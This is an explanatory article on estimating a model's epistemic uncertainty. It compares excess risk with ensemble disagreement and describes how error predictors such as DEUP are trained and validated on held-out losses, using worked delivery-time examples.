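# Training a separate model to predict a learner's epistemic uncertainty, and how such estimates are validated

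## Risk, noise and lack of knowledge

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction is a machine learning technique in which a second model estimates how much of a first model's error on each input comes from lack of knowledge. The rest comes from noise, the unpredictable variation in outcomes that occurs even when the circumstances are the same. Noise causes *aleatoric* uncertainty, while lack of knowledge causes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data or a better model could remove.

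Suppose a model predicts how many days a parcel will take to arrive. On one route, the customs office is erratic, and the company has records of fifty thousand deliveries. Another route opened last week, and the company has records of four. The model may miss by two days on average on both routes. More records will hardly improve the predictions for the old route, but they probably will improve those for the new one. Some decisions depend on this difference, which can't be seen from the size of the expected error. In active learning, for example, an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that ranking the candidates by total uncertainty directs part of the labelling effort to inputs that are merely noisy.

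### Loss, risk and excess risk

The main predictor, $f$, is the model whose uncertainty we want to estimate. It takes an input $x$ (the route, the weight, the date) and returns a prediction $f(x)$. A loss function $\ell$ compares the prediction with the actual outcome and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is the squared loss, which is the square of the difference between outcome and prediction. For classification, where the model predicts a probability for each label, the usual choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label.

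The remaining definitions follow Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, the paper that gave direct epistemic uncertainty prediction its name. The pointwise risk is the expected loss of the main predictor at one input, averaged over the outcomes possible there:

$$R(f,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, f(x)) \mid X = x\big]$$

The average is over outcomes $Y$, with the input held fixed. In the parcel example, it is the mean loss over many imaginary shipments that all give the model the same input.

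Some of this loss would remain under any prediction whatever. The Bayes predictor $f^*$ is the best possible predictor: at every input it makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution of outcomes. Nobody has such a predictor outside of simulations, but it fixes the floor. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that even the Bayes predictor suffers, $A(x) = R(f^*,x)$, and the excess risk is whatever the main predictor loses on top of that:

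$$ER(f,x) = R(f,x) - A(x)$$

The excess risk, which some papers call regret, is never negative, because no predictor has a lower expected loss than the Bayes predictor at any input. Lahlou and colleagues propose it as the measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is the part of the expected loss that a better predictor could avoid.

The floor depends on what the input contains, so it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If the model receives only the route, the difference between light and heavy parcels counts as noise, but the model can learn that difference if the weight is added to the input. Gillis and Trappenberg make the general point that the same variability can count as noise or as lack of knowledge, depending on the features and the class of models.

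For squared loss the excess risk has a simple form. Let $\mu(x)$ be the true mean of the outcome at $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ its variance. Write the error $Y - f(x)$ as the sum of $Y - \mu(x)$, which is noise with mean zero, and $\mu(x) - f(x)$, which is a fixed number. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because the noise averages to zero, and two terms remain:

$$R(f,x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2$$

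The Bayes predictor is $\mu$, so $A(x) = \sigma^2(x)$ and the excess risk is $(f(x)-\mu(x))^2$, the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

Suppose a parcel's delivery time has a true mean of 3 days and a variance of 4, and a model predicts 5 days. The pointwise risk is $4 + (5-3)^2 = 8$. Noise accounts for 4 of this, and excess risk for the other 4. If more training data moved the prediction to 4 days, the risk would fall to 5. At a prediction of 3 days the risk would be 4, and collecting more data could not reduce it further.

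For log loss the corresponding floor is the entropy of the true label distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the labels. With $p$ for the true distribution at $x$ and $q$ for the model's prediction, the excess risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$ER(f,x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

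Under log loss, the excess risk is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give an example with two labels in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, so the excess risk is 0.29 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The entropy of the true distribution is about 0.33 nats, which brings the pointwise risk to about 0.62. Under a loss that counts only wrong labels, the same prediction has zero excess risk, because the model's top choice is "cat", which is also the best choice. How much a model has left to learn at an input therefore depends on the loss as well as on the model.

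Excess risk can arise in two ways. The learner may not find the best function within its reach, because its training data and computing time are finite. Or that function may still perform worse than the Bayes predictor, because the Bayes predictor lies outside the set of functions the learner can reach. This second case is called misspecification. For example, if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, a million extra data points will determine the line precisely, but it will still be wrong wherever the curve bends away from it. Only a more flexible model removes that part of the excess risk.

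### How models disagree

The formulas above contain $\mu(x)$ or $p$, the very things that the main predictor is trying to learn, so nobody can simply compute the excess risk on ordinary data. Most research has used a substitute. Several models that all fit the training data will often differ in their predictions at a new input, and where they differ, the data have evidently not settled the answer. The spread of these predictions is the disagreement. The models can be the members of an ensemble, or samples from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over models: it starts from prior assumptions and gives more weight to the models that fit the observed data better. (Bayesian posteriors and the Bayes predictor share a name and little else.)

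The simplest way to get such a spread is to train a deep ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several neural networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The traditional method for ensembles gives each network its own random resample of the data, but this made results worse in their experiments; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. For regression, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the $\sigma_m^2(x)$, which estimates the noise, plus the variance of the $\mu_m(x)$ around their average, which is the disagreement. If five networks predict 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6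 days for the parcel above, the disagreement is 0.5, while the excess risk of their average, 5 days, is 4. Researchers dispute which of these two quantities should be called epistemic uncertainty.

In classification, the usual disagreement score is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It equals the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both members say 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because the members agree that "cat" is as likely as not. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from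 each member's prediction to the average one, which is the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, which makes overfitting less likely. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network many times, dropping a new random selection of units each time, so each pass uses a slightly different network. For regression, the sample variance of the passes measures their disagreement, and the full predictive variance adds a noise term that is the same at every input. For classification, the mutual information formula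 applies to the passes as it does to ensemble members. Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure by proving that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to a Bayesian posterior. The approximation is narrow because all the passes stay close to one trained solution, whereas separately trained networks end up in quite different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

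A Gaussian process needs no sampling at all, because the spread comes out of a formula. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, describe it as a probability distribution over functions. A covariance function, or kernel, $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. In the most common choice the covariance is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Learning from data then works as if one drew functions at random from this distribution and threw away all those that disagree with the observations (the actual calculation takes a few lines of matrix algebra). The disagreement at a new input $x_*$ is the variance of the functions that survive. With noisy observations it is

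$$k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the training inputs and $x_*$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the amount that the data have removed. With one noise-free training point and the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$ for inputs at distance $d$, the formula reduces to $1 - \exp(-d^2)$: zero at the training point, 0.63 at distance 1, and practically the full 1 at distance 3.

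Wang (2020), in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression*, notes that the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends only on the inputs, not on the observed outcomes. Once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, a new observation lowers the variance around it by the same amount whether it matches the model's prediction or is far from it.

### Scores and how to grade them

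Experiments that evaluate such scores often use three measures. The Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, from −1 for exactly reversed order to 1 for identical order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen member of one group (such as wrong predictions) above a randomly chosen member of another (such as right ones). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen.

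Multiplying an uncertainty score by ten changes neither its Spearman correlation nor its AUROC, because both depend only on order. Reading the score as an amount of loss, or subtracting an estimate of noise from it, also requires the scale to be right.

### Errors as training data

No dataset contains a parcel's true mean delivery time or the noise variance, but the main predictor's losses can be observed. Once a parcel that was not used in training arrives, comparing its delivery time with the prediction gives an out-of-sample error. If the prediction is 5 days, an arrival after 4 days gives a squared loss of 1, and an arrival after 1 day gives 16. A single loss is little evidence of the pointwise risk, which is the average loss over many such parcels and is 8 in the example. Regression models routinely estimate averages like this from noisy examples.

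One can train a second model, the error predictor, to predict the main predictor's expected loss from the input. The losses it is trained on must come from examples the main predictor has not seen, because a flexible network can bring its losses on its training set close to zero while remaining badly wrong elsewhere. Subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss gives an estimate of the excess risk. When there is no estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, Lahlou and colleagues use the predicted loss itself as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

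## Excess risk and model disagreement as measures of epistemic uncertainty

When all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their disagreement is low and their excess risk is high. Epistemic uncertainty is then low if the term refers to disagreement and high if it refers to excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues argue for defining it as excess risk, because models in practice are nearly always misspecified and disagreement leaves out the resulting error.

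### The argument from misspecification

They start from the view that epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that a learner could reduce. Let $h^*$ be the function with the lowest average loss over all inputs among those that the learner could choose. More data would narrow the gap between the trained model $f$ and $h^*$, and a better choice of model would narrow the gap between $h^*$ and the Bayes predictor $f^*$. Both gaps therefore count as epistemic uncertainty, and the excess risk includes both because it compares $f$ directly with $f^*$.

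Disagreement reflects only the gap between $f$ and $h^*$. Ensemble members and posterior samples all belong to the learner's hypothesis class, and as data accumulate, a Bayesian posterior concentrates around $h^*$, the best function in that class, however bad it is. Disagreement therefore shrinks towards zero, while the distance from $h^*$ to $f^*$ stays the same.

Lahlou and colleagues argue that what training finds matters more than what a network could represent. The prior, regularization, early stopping, limited computing time and the built-in biases of gradient descent all restrict the search, especially when data are scarce. $h^*$ and $f^*$ can therefore differ in practice, even though large neural networks can represent almost any function.

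Whether a learner can reduce the error caused by this restriction depends on its model. A straight line can't fit a curve, however many examples it is given. In a neural network, though, the set of functions that training can reach depends partly on the training data, so new examples from a badly fitted region can move that set closer to the Bayes predictor. A learner that chooses its own examples should therefore sample such regions, but a low disagreement score would steer it away from them. This step of the argument is the most open to dispute, since it holds only for flexible models. For a rigid model, the error from misspecification counts as epistemic only if changing the model counts as gaining knowledge.

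At a single input, the excess risk can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two squared gaps. Suppose the true mean delivery time is 3 days, the best reachable function predicts 4, and the trained model predicts 5. Each gap is one day, so the squared gaps sum to 2, but the excess risk is $(5-3)^2 = 4$. If chance variation in a small dataset had instead led the trained model to predict 3, the excess risk would be zero, even though each gap would still be one day.

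### Confident and wrong

Suppose five ensemble members predict 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 days for this parcel. Their variance is 0.02, while the excess risk of their average is 4. If the true mean were 5 days, the excess risk would be zero, but the variance would still be 0.02.

For squared loss, the members' average excess risk exactly equals their disagreement plus the excess risk of their average prediction. Here, the members' excess risks range from $1.8^2$ to $2.2^2$ and average 4.02, which is the sum of the disagreement (0.02) and the excess risk of the average prediction (4). Disagreement is therefore the part of the members' average excess risk that averaging their predictions removes. Disagreement alone doesn't limit how large the remaining part can be.

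Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a Gaussian process fitted to points from the intervals 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2. Between these intervals, the true function lies far outside the Gaussian process's standard deviation band. When they add five points and fit again, the standard deviation drops to almost zero everywhere. The first fit's errors between the intervals cannot widen the band while the kernel stays fixed, but an error predictor can learn from them. When Lahlou and colleagues train one to map the first Gaussian process's variance to its squared error, the uncertainty estimates between the intervals become more reasonable. This is a single toy function, and refitting the kernel to the new outcomes might also have widened the band.

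### How much error disagreement misses

On ordinary data nobody knows the true mean, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, therefore use a simulated process with one input between 0 and 1. On the left the true function oscillates quickly and there is hardly any noise, while on the right it is smooth and the noise is strong. They draw 20 training sets from this process and train 10 networks with different random seeds on each. (The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.) The 200 networks show how much the prediction at each input varies between training runs, and how far the average prediction $\bar f(x)$ lies from the truth. This second distance is the bias. Averaged over training runs, the expected squared loss is

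$$\sigma^2(x) + \big(\bar f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

which is noise plus squared bias plus variance. The last two terms together are the average excess risk.

The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement can include variation from the seed but not from the data. With 100 training examples, the true variance, measured across the 200 networks and averaged over the test inputs, was 0.041. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007, Monte Carlo dropout's was 0.009 and a Gaussian process's was 0.008. With 500 examples, the true variance fell to 0.013 and the ensemble's estimate to 0.004.

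None of these estimates includes the bias, which was larger. With 100 examples, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average. The average of a squared quantity is never below the square of its average, so the squared bias averaged at least 0.022, three times the ensemble's variance.

Some Bayesian approximations overestimated epistemic uncertainty instead. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method of sampling from the posterior, gave a variance of 2.131, about fifty times too high, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained solution, gave 4.211. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to the methods' failure to learn the function from so little data. They advise users to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, which suits the ensembles in their experiment better than it suits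 these two methods.

The bias does appear in the noise estimate. A network that predicts both a mean and a noise variance learns the variance from its own errors, and it cannot distinguish systematic error from noise. Its expected variance estimate therefore equals the whole pointwise risk, which is 8 for the parcel. The ensemble would attribute almost all of the parcel's uncertainty to noise, with a noise variance of 8 and a disagreement of 0.02, when noise and excess risk are 4 each. Direct prediction can make the same mistake, because subtracting this noise estimate from a correctly predicted loss of 8 gives an estimated excess risk of zero.

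Jiménez and colleagues also used real data, about 1.2 million New York taxi trips. They split the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. By their count, the deep ensemble's variance was too low for about 80% of the test trips. Its average variance was 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 for the 500 networks. This shortfall was much smaller than in the simulation, but the true means are unknown for the taxi data, so the bias could be of any size.

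Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account of the missing variance. They randomly reweight the training examples many times, retrain each time, and compute the mutual information across all the resulting networks. They prove that, if the model is correctly specified, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the data grow. The estimate splits into a part due to seeds and a part due to the reweighted data. In experiments, the data part was 11% of the size of the seed part on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 30% on the much larger ImageNet, 37% on news articles, and 66% on a set of only 900 skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble came close to the seed part in size and ranked the test inputs almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.95. By these figures, ensembles capture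 between half and nine-tenths of the total.

This result answers the objection that ensembles miss most of the variance. It doesn't address bias, because the proof assumes that there is none, and Jain and Bates themselves call correct specification doubtful for deep networks. Most of the variance comes from the seeds, and averaging over many members removes that part from the ensemble's prediction. This is why Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. A large ensemble's disagreement therefore mostly measures error that its average prediction no longer has. Disagreement may still be high where the remaining error is high, but it is only an indirect sign of that error.

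*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which an ensemble has excess risk but no disagreement. Every training example has the same input, and its label is a fair coin flip. At a second input, which never occurs in training, a hidden bit fixes the label. Without knowing the bit, the best prediction there is 50:50, and if every member of the ensemble has learned to predict this, the members don't disagree. Yet the excess risk under log loss is 0.69 nats, because anyone who knows the bit can predict the label with certainty. In another of Young's settings, the models fit their training data exactly, and the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the disagreement even though the data are the same.

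Young's coin-flip example also challenges the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. A million more examples at the first input would not reduce its 0.69 nats of uncertainty, whereas one label at the second input would remove the same amount. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how one can acquire data, much as whether the error of a straight-line fit is reducible depends on whether one can change the model.

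### Where the two measures agree

An exact Bayesian learner's posterior would still give both values of the hidden bit equal probability after the coin flips, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the same as the excess risk. This equality is an instance of a general identity.

Take a learner whose posterior gives equal probability to true means of 3, 5 and 7 days. Under squared loss its best prediction is the posterior mean, 5 days. The excess risk is then 4, 0 or 4, depending on which value is true, and the average is about 2.67. The variance of 3, 5 and 7 is also 2.67, and necessarily so, because both calculations average the squared distance from the mean. In general, if $\mu$ is the unknown true mean and the learner predicts its posterior average $m$,

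$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m-\mu)^2 \mid \text{data}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu \mid \text{data})$$

Under log loss, the learner predicts the average $\bar q$ of the candidate label distributions $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If $p_\theta$ is the true distribution, the excess risk is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, \bar q)$, and averaging this over the posterior gives the mutual information between label and parameters. In the earlier example of two members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the excess risk of predicting 0.5 is 0.37 nats whichever member is right. Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* that, averaged over inputs and datasets, the lowest excess risk any learner can achieve under log loss equals the conditional mutual information. Paplhám and colleagues therefore treat mutual information and posterior variance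 as estimates of the excess risk at each input, rather than as alternatives to it.

The identity requires a prior and a noise model that match the process behind the data, an exact posterior, and a prediction that is the posterior average. Even then, it holds only on average. For the learner above, the expected excess risk is 2.67, but the actual value is either 0 or 4. If the learner's assumptions are right, these differences average out over many inputs. If an ensemble's disagreement is usually near 0.02 but its excess risk is usually near 4, the gap is too consistent to be chance, and the spread of its members is a poor substitute for a correct posterior.

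### A fact about the model or a state of belief

Excess risk depends on the truth, which is not available to the learner, so it can be zero by chance. Suppose the model has four records for the new parcel route and happens to predict exactly the true mean. Its excess risk is zero, but nobody could know that from four records, and it seems odd to say that the model has no epistemic uncertainty there. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, raise this objection and also criticize posterior spread for leaving out bias.

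Wizgall and colleagues propose averaging the excess risk over every truth that remains plausible given the data, using a correct posterior separate from the model being evaluated. For squared loss, the result is the variance of the plausible truths plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and their mean. If 2, 3 and 4 days are equally plausible and the model predicts 5, the result is $0.67 + 4 = 4.67$. If it predicts 3, the result is 0.67, so even a lucky guess leaves some uncertainty. The correct posterior is available only where researchers have generated the outcomes themselves. On such data, all 17 methods tested followed the posterior variance more closely than they followed the new target, and an error predictor was one of the two weakest.

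The objection is weaker against an error predictor's output than against excess risk as a definition. An error predictor learns the average loss over inputs it treats as similar, so it cannot single out an input where the main predictor was right by luck. For little-known routes, it averages over lucky and unlucky predictions, and its estimate stays high for all of them. The output is then itself a kind of belief, based on past errors instead of a prior over functions.

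Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, put excess risk and model disagreement in one formula. They score the true distribution on outcomes drawn from each model's predicted distribution. For squared loss, the expected score is the average noise variance that the models predict, plus their disagreement, plus the squared distance between their average prediction and the true mean. The third term, which they call grounding, is the excess risk of the average prediction, and it is the only term that requires knowing the true mean. They decline to call disagreement epistemic because its formula doesn't describe what would happen if the learner received more data.

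Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would reserve the word "uncertainty" for beliefs. They define it as the loss a decision-maker expects, under its own beliefs, from the action those beliefs make best. This is the variance of the beliefs under squared loss and their entropy under log loss. They treat excess loss measured against real outcomes as a measure of predictive performance, which they still consider important: "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model."

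Bickford Smith and colleagues also doubt that mutual information measures reducible uncertainty. How far uncertainty will fall depends on which data arrive and how the model updates on them, and mutual information only estimates this from the model's current beliefs. In small simulations with exact inference and a model able to recover the true process, the estimate was often far off when there were few observations. Even so, selecting training examples by mutual information worked better in active learning than selecting them by the entropy of the prediction, although entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest this is because active learning adds only a few labels at a time, and mutual information more closely tracks the short-run gain in knowledge about the parameters.

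The right measure for the parcel company depends on the decision. If it is deciding whether to rely on the current prediction for a route, error from any source matters, including bias that more records would not remove. If it is deciding where to collect another hundred records, it needs to know how much they would improve the predictions. High excess risk is a poor guide to that improvement when the model is too rigid to learn from the new records.

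## Training an error predictor on held-out errors

Lahlou and colleagues' procedure, DEUP, starts from a trained main predictor, labelled examples held out from its training, and an estimate of the noise. The procedure has few steps when the training set is fixed. It needs more care when the main predictor keeps acquiring data, because each new example changes the errors that the error predictor has to predict.

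### With a fixed training set

1. Run the main predictor $f$ on each held-out example $(x_i, y_i)$ and record the loss $l_i = \ell(y_i, f(x_i))$.
2. Train the error predictor $e$ on the pairs $(x_i, l_i)$, minimizing the squared difference between $e(x_i)$ and $l_i$.
3. Subtract the noise estimate $a(x)$. The result, $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$, is the estimated excess risk.

Suppose the parcel company holds back four parcels from each of two routes, and the error predictor can give only one number per route.

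| | Old route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted delivery time (days) | 6 | 5 |
| Actual delivery times | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 7 |
| Squared losses | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 16, 9, 9, 4 |
| Error predictor's output | 5 | 9.5 |
| Noise estimate | 5 | 4 |
| Estimated excess risk | 0 | 5.5 |

The error predictor's output is the mean of the losses on each route, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. The same holds for the full distribution of outcomes. If $L$ is the random loss at input $x$ and the error predictor returns the number $c$, then

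$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c - L)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(L \mid x) + \big(c - R(f,x)\big)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c = R(f,x)$, the pointwise risk. Minimizing the absolute difference instead would give the median loss, which is 9 on the new route. *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, a 2025 paper, also evaluates a loss predictor by its expected squared difference from the actual loss.

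If the new route has a true mean of 3 days and a variance of 4, as in the earlier example, its true excess risk is 4, so the estimate of 5.5 is too high. Four losses are too few for a precise estimate. If delivery times are normally distributed, a single loss on this route has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 9.8. The average of four losses therefore has a standard error of about 4.9, and reducing it to 1 would take 96 parcels.

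No company has 96 spare parcels for every combination of route, weight and date. A neural network can still estimate the expected loss for each combination by pooling the losses of inputs that it treats as similar. Pooling limits how fine the estimates can be, since two routes that the error predictor can't distinguish receive the same predicted loss.

Holding out examples also leaves the main predictor with less training data. If the company sets aside a fifth of its records for the error predictor, the main predictor trains on only the other four fifths.

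Losses on the training set underestimate the error on new data, so they are a poor substitute for held-out losses when there are few records. Suppose the main predictor predicts the average of the $n$ past delivery times on a route with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Its squared loss averages $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ on those records, because the prediction was fitted to them, and $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ on a new parcel. With a variance of 4, these averages are 3 and 5 for four records, and both are practically 4 for fifty thousand.

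An error predictor trained on the training-set losses would therefore predict a lower error for the route with four records than for an equally noisy route with fifty thousand. Subtracting the noise from that prediction would give the four-record route an excess risk of −1, when the true average is 1. The underestimate is largest where records are scarcest, which is where the estimate matters most, and a flexible network makes it larger.

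### With a growing training set

The simple procedure is hard to use in active learning for two reasons. Labels are expensive, so none can be spared for a held-out set. The main predictor is also retrained as new labels arrive, so the recorded errors become outdated.

Suppose the main predictor expects the first parcel on a new route to take 5 days, but the parcel arrives after 1 day. The squared-error loss is 16. After the company adds the record and retrains, the prediction for that route drops to 2 days, so the loss on the same parcel would now be 1. The old pair of route and loss is now out of date. If the error predictor receives only the route as input, it will keep recommending a route that the main predictor has already learned.

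Lahlou and colleagues deal with the shortage of labels through the order of events. Until a new example enters the training set, it is out-of-sample for the current main predictor. Each round therefore runs as follows:

1. Fit the main predictor to the current dataset.
2. Fit the error predictor to the errors collected so far.
3. Use the estimated excess risk to choose a new input, and obtain its outcome.
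4. Record the main predictor's loss on this new example.
5. Add the example to the dataset, and start again.

Each newly labeled example is first used to test the main predictor and then added to its training data. The example is out-of-sample for every version of the predictor trained before it was added, so the fiftieth new example could supply fifty errors, and the first fifty together could supply 1,275. Using them all would require keeping every old version in memory. Lahlou and colleagues use only the latest of these versions, which gives one error per example.

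Staleness needs a different remedy. The expected loss at $x$ now depends on the dataset $z$ as well as on $x$, so ideally the error predictor would take both as input. A dataset is an awkward input, though, since it is large and keeps growing. Lahlou and colleagues replace it with a few numbers that describe the dataset near $x$, which they call stationarizing features:

$$\phi_z(x) = \big(x,\; s,\; \log \hat q(x \mid z),\; \log \hat V(z, x)\big)$$

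Here $\hat q$ is an estimate of the density of the training inputs around $x$, and $\hat V$ is a model variance, such as the variance of a Gaussian process or the disagreement of an ensemble fitted to $z$. The bit $s$ is 1 if $x$ is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't. It lets the error predictor also train on in-sample errors, which show how low the uncertainty should be at points already learned. The input $x$ itself is optional.

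With these features, the two losses on the new route no longer conflict. The loss of 16 belongs to a point with low density and high variance, and the loss of 1 to a point with higher density and lower variance. The error predictor learns the relation between thin data and large errors, which changes much less from round to round than the places where the data are thin.

The error predictor takes the ensemble's disagreement as an input, even though it is meant to replace disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. It learns from observed errors how much loss to expect at a given level of disagreement. If an ensemble's disagreement is usually 0.02 where its excess risk is 4, the error predictor can learn to return a high loss at 0.02. But if the ensemble is right at one input and wrong at another, and both have the same disagreement and density, the predictor can't tell them apart from these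 features alone.

Adding $x$ would help separate them, but it would also make overfitting easier. Lahlou and colleagues chose a different set of features for almost every task. To find the maximum of a one-dimensional function, they used $x$ and the variance of a Gaussian process. In higher dimensions they dropped $x$ because the error predictor overfitted to it. For reinforcement learning they used only the log density, and for image classification they used the log density, the log variance and the bit, without the image. Their tests of different combinations confirm that the choice matters, so anyone applying the method to a new task has to choose the features again.

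The errors used to train the error predictor come from inputs the learner selected, not from a random sample. If the learner mostly selects inputs with high estimated uncertainty, it collects few errors from regions where the estimates are low, so an estimate that is wrongly low can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Filling the error set in advance

In the first round there are no errors to learn from, and waiting for them to accumulate may cost too much if each label requires a laboratory experiment. Lahlou and colleagues therefore generate errors from the initial dataset by a form of cross-validation. They split the dataset at random into $K$ equal parts, train a temporary main predictor and fit the stationarizing features on $K-1$ of them, and record the features and losses on the remaining part. They repeat this with new splits until the number of recorded errors is a small multiple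 of the number of initial examples.

In the function-optimization experiments, the initial points were split into two halves. The temporary predictor was trained on one half and its out-of-sample errors were measured on the other, and then the halves swapped roles. In-sample errors were also kept, and the whole procedure was run twice, so each initial point produced four records. The one-dimensional function had six initial points, which gave 24 records.

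The temporary predictors are trained on less data than the final one, so their errors are larger. For example, if the prediction is the average of four records with variance 4, the mean excess risk is 1. With only two of those records, it is 2. The stationarizing features partly correct for this because they describe the smaller dataset, so the error predictor is trained on the larger error paired with a lower density. An error predictor that receives only $x$ can't make this correction.

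Another weakness of random splits is that the held-out examples resemble the training examples, so the error predictor is not trained on unfamiliar inputs. For image classification on CIFAR-10, Lahlou and colleagues therefore held out whole classes. In each of five folds, they trained the temporary networks on eight of the ten classes and recorded the errors on the other two. They then trained the final main predictor, density estimator and variance estimator on all ten.

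This requires a loss for images whose true class is not among those the network can predict. Their networks give a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and the loss is the sum of the log losses for these probabilities. For an image from a missing class, the right answer is "no" for every class. If a network that has never trained on trucks gives a truck a 0.9 probability of being a cat and almost zero for everything else, the loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.9) \approx 2.3$. If the probability for cat were 0.1 instead, the loss would be about 0.1.

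Data without classes can be split by where the inputs lie instead. In *GeoQ*, Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026) estimate the errors of surrogate models, neural networks that imitate slow scientific simulations. They group the training inputs into clusters, leave out one cluster at a time, train a surrogate on the rest, and record its errors on the omitted cluster. For a one-dimensional function with training data between 0.25 and 0.75, they instead train on ten progressively narrower intervals and record the errors just outside each one. They recommend random folds when the surrogate will be used on inputs among its training data, and clusters when it will extrapolate. Fewer, larger clusters imitate longer extrapolations but leave less training data each time one is omitted.

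Holding out a class or cluster simulates only one kind of unfamiliar input. A network trained on held-out classes of photographs may still be given a blurred image or an X-ray. Nguyen and colleagues therefore check each error estimate by measuring how far the new input's features lie from those in the error predictor's training data. If the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances within that data, they mark the estimate as unsupported.

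### Training on the logarithm of the error

Losses often differ by several orders of magnitude, so the largest ones dominate squared-loss regression. Overestimating a loss of 100 by 10% adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 0.1 for a loss of 0.01 adds less than 0.01. Lahlou and colleagues therefore trained the error predictor on the logarithm of the error in the optimization and image experiments. This evens out the scale but also changes the quantity the predictor estimates.

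Suppose the main predictor's loss at some input is 0.01 half the time and 1.00 the other half. The pointwise risk is the average, 0.505. The base-10 logarithms of the losses are −2 and 0, so an error predictor trained on them learns the average, −1. Converting back gives $10^{-1} = 0.10$, about a fifth of the risk. This is the geometric mean of the losses, which is below the ordinary mean unless the loss is constant.

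Training on the log of the loss can also change how two inputs rank. If the loss at a second input is always 0.20, the log-trained error predictor estimates 0.20 for that input and 0.10 for the first, so it ranks the second as more uncertain. The first input has the higher pointwise risk, however, at 0.505 compared with 0.20 for the second.

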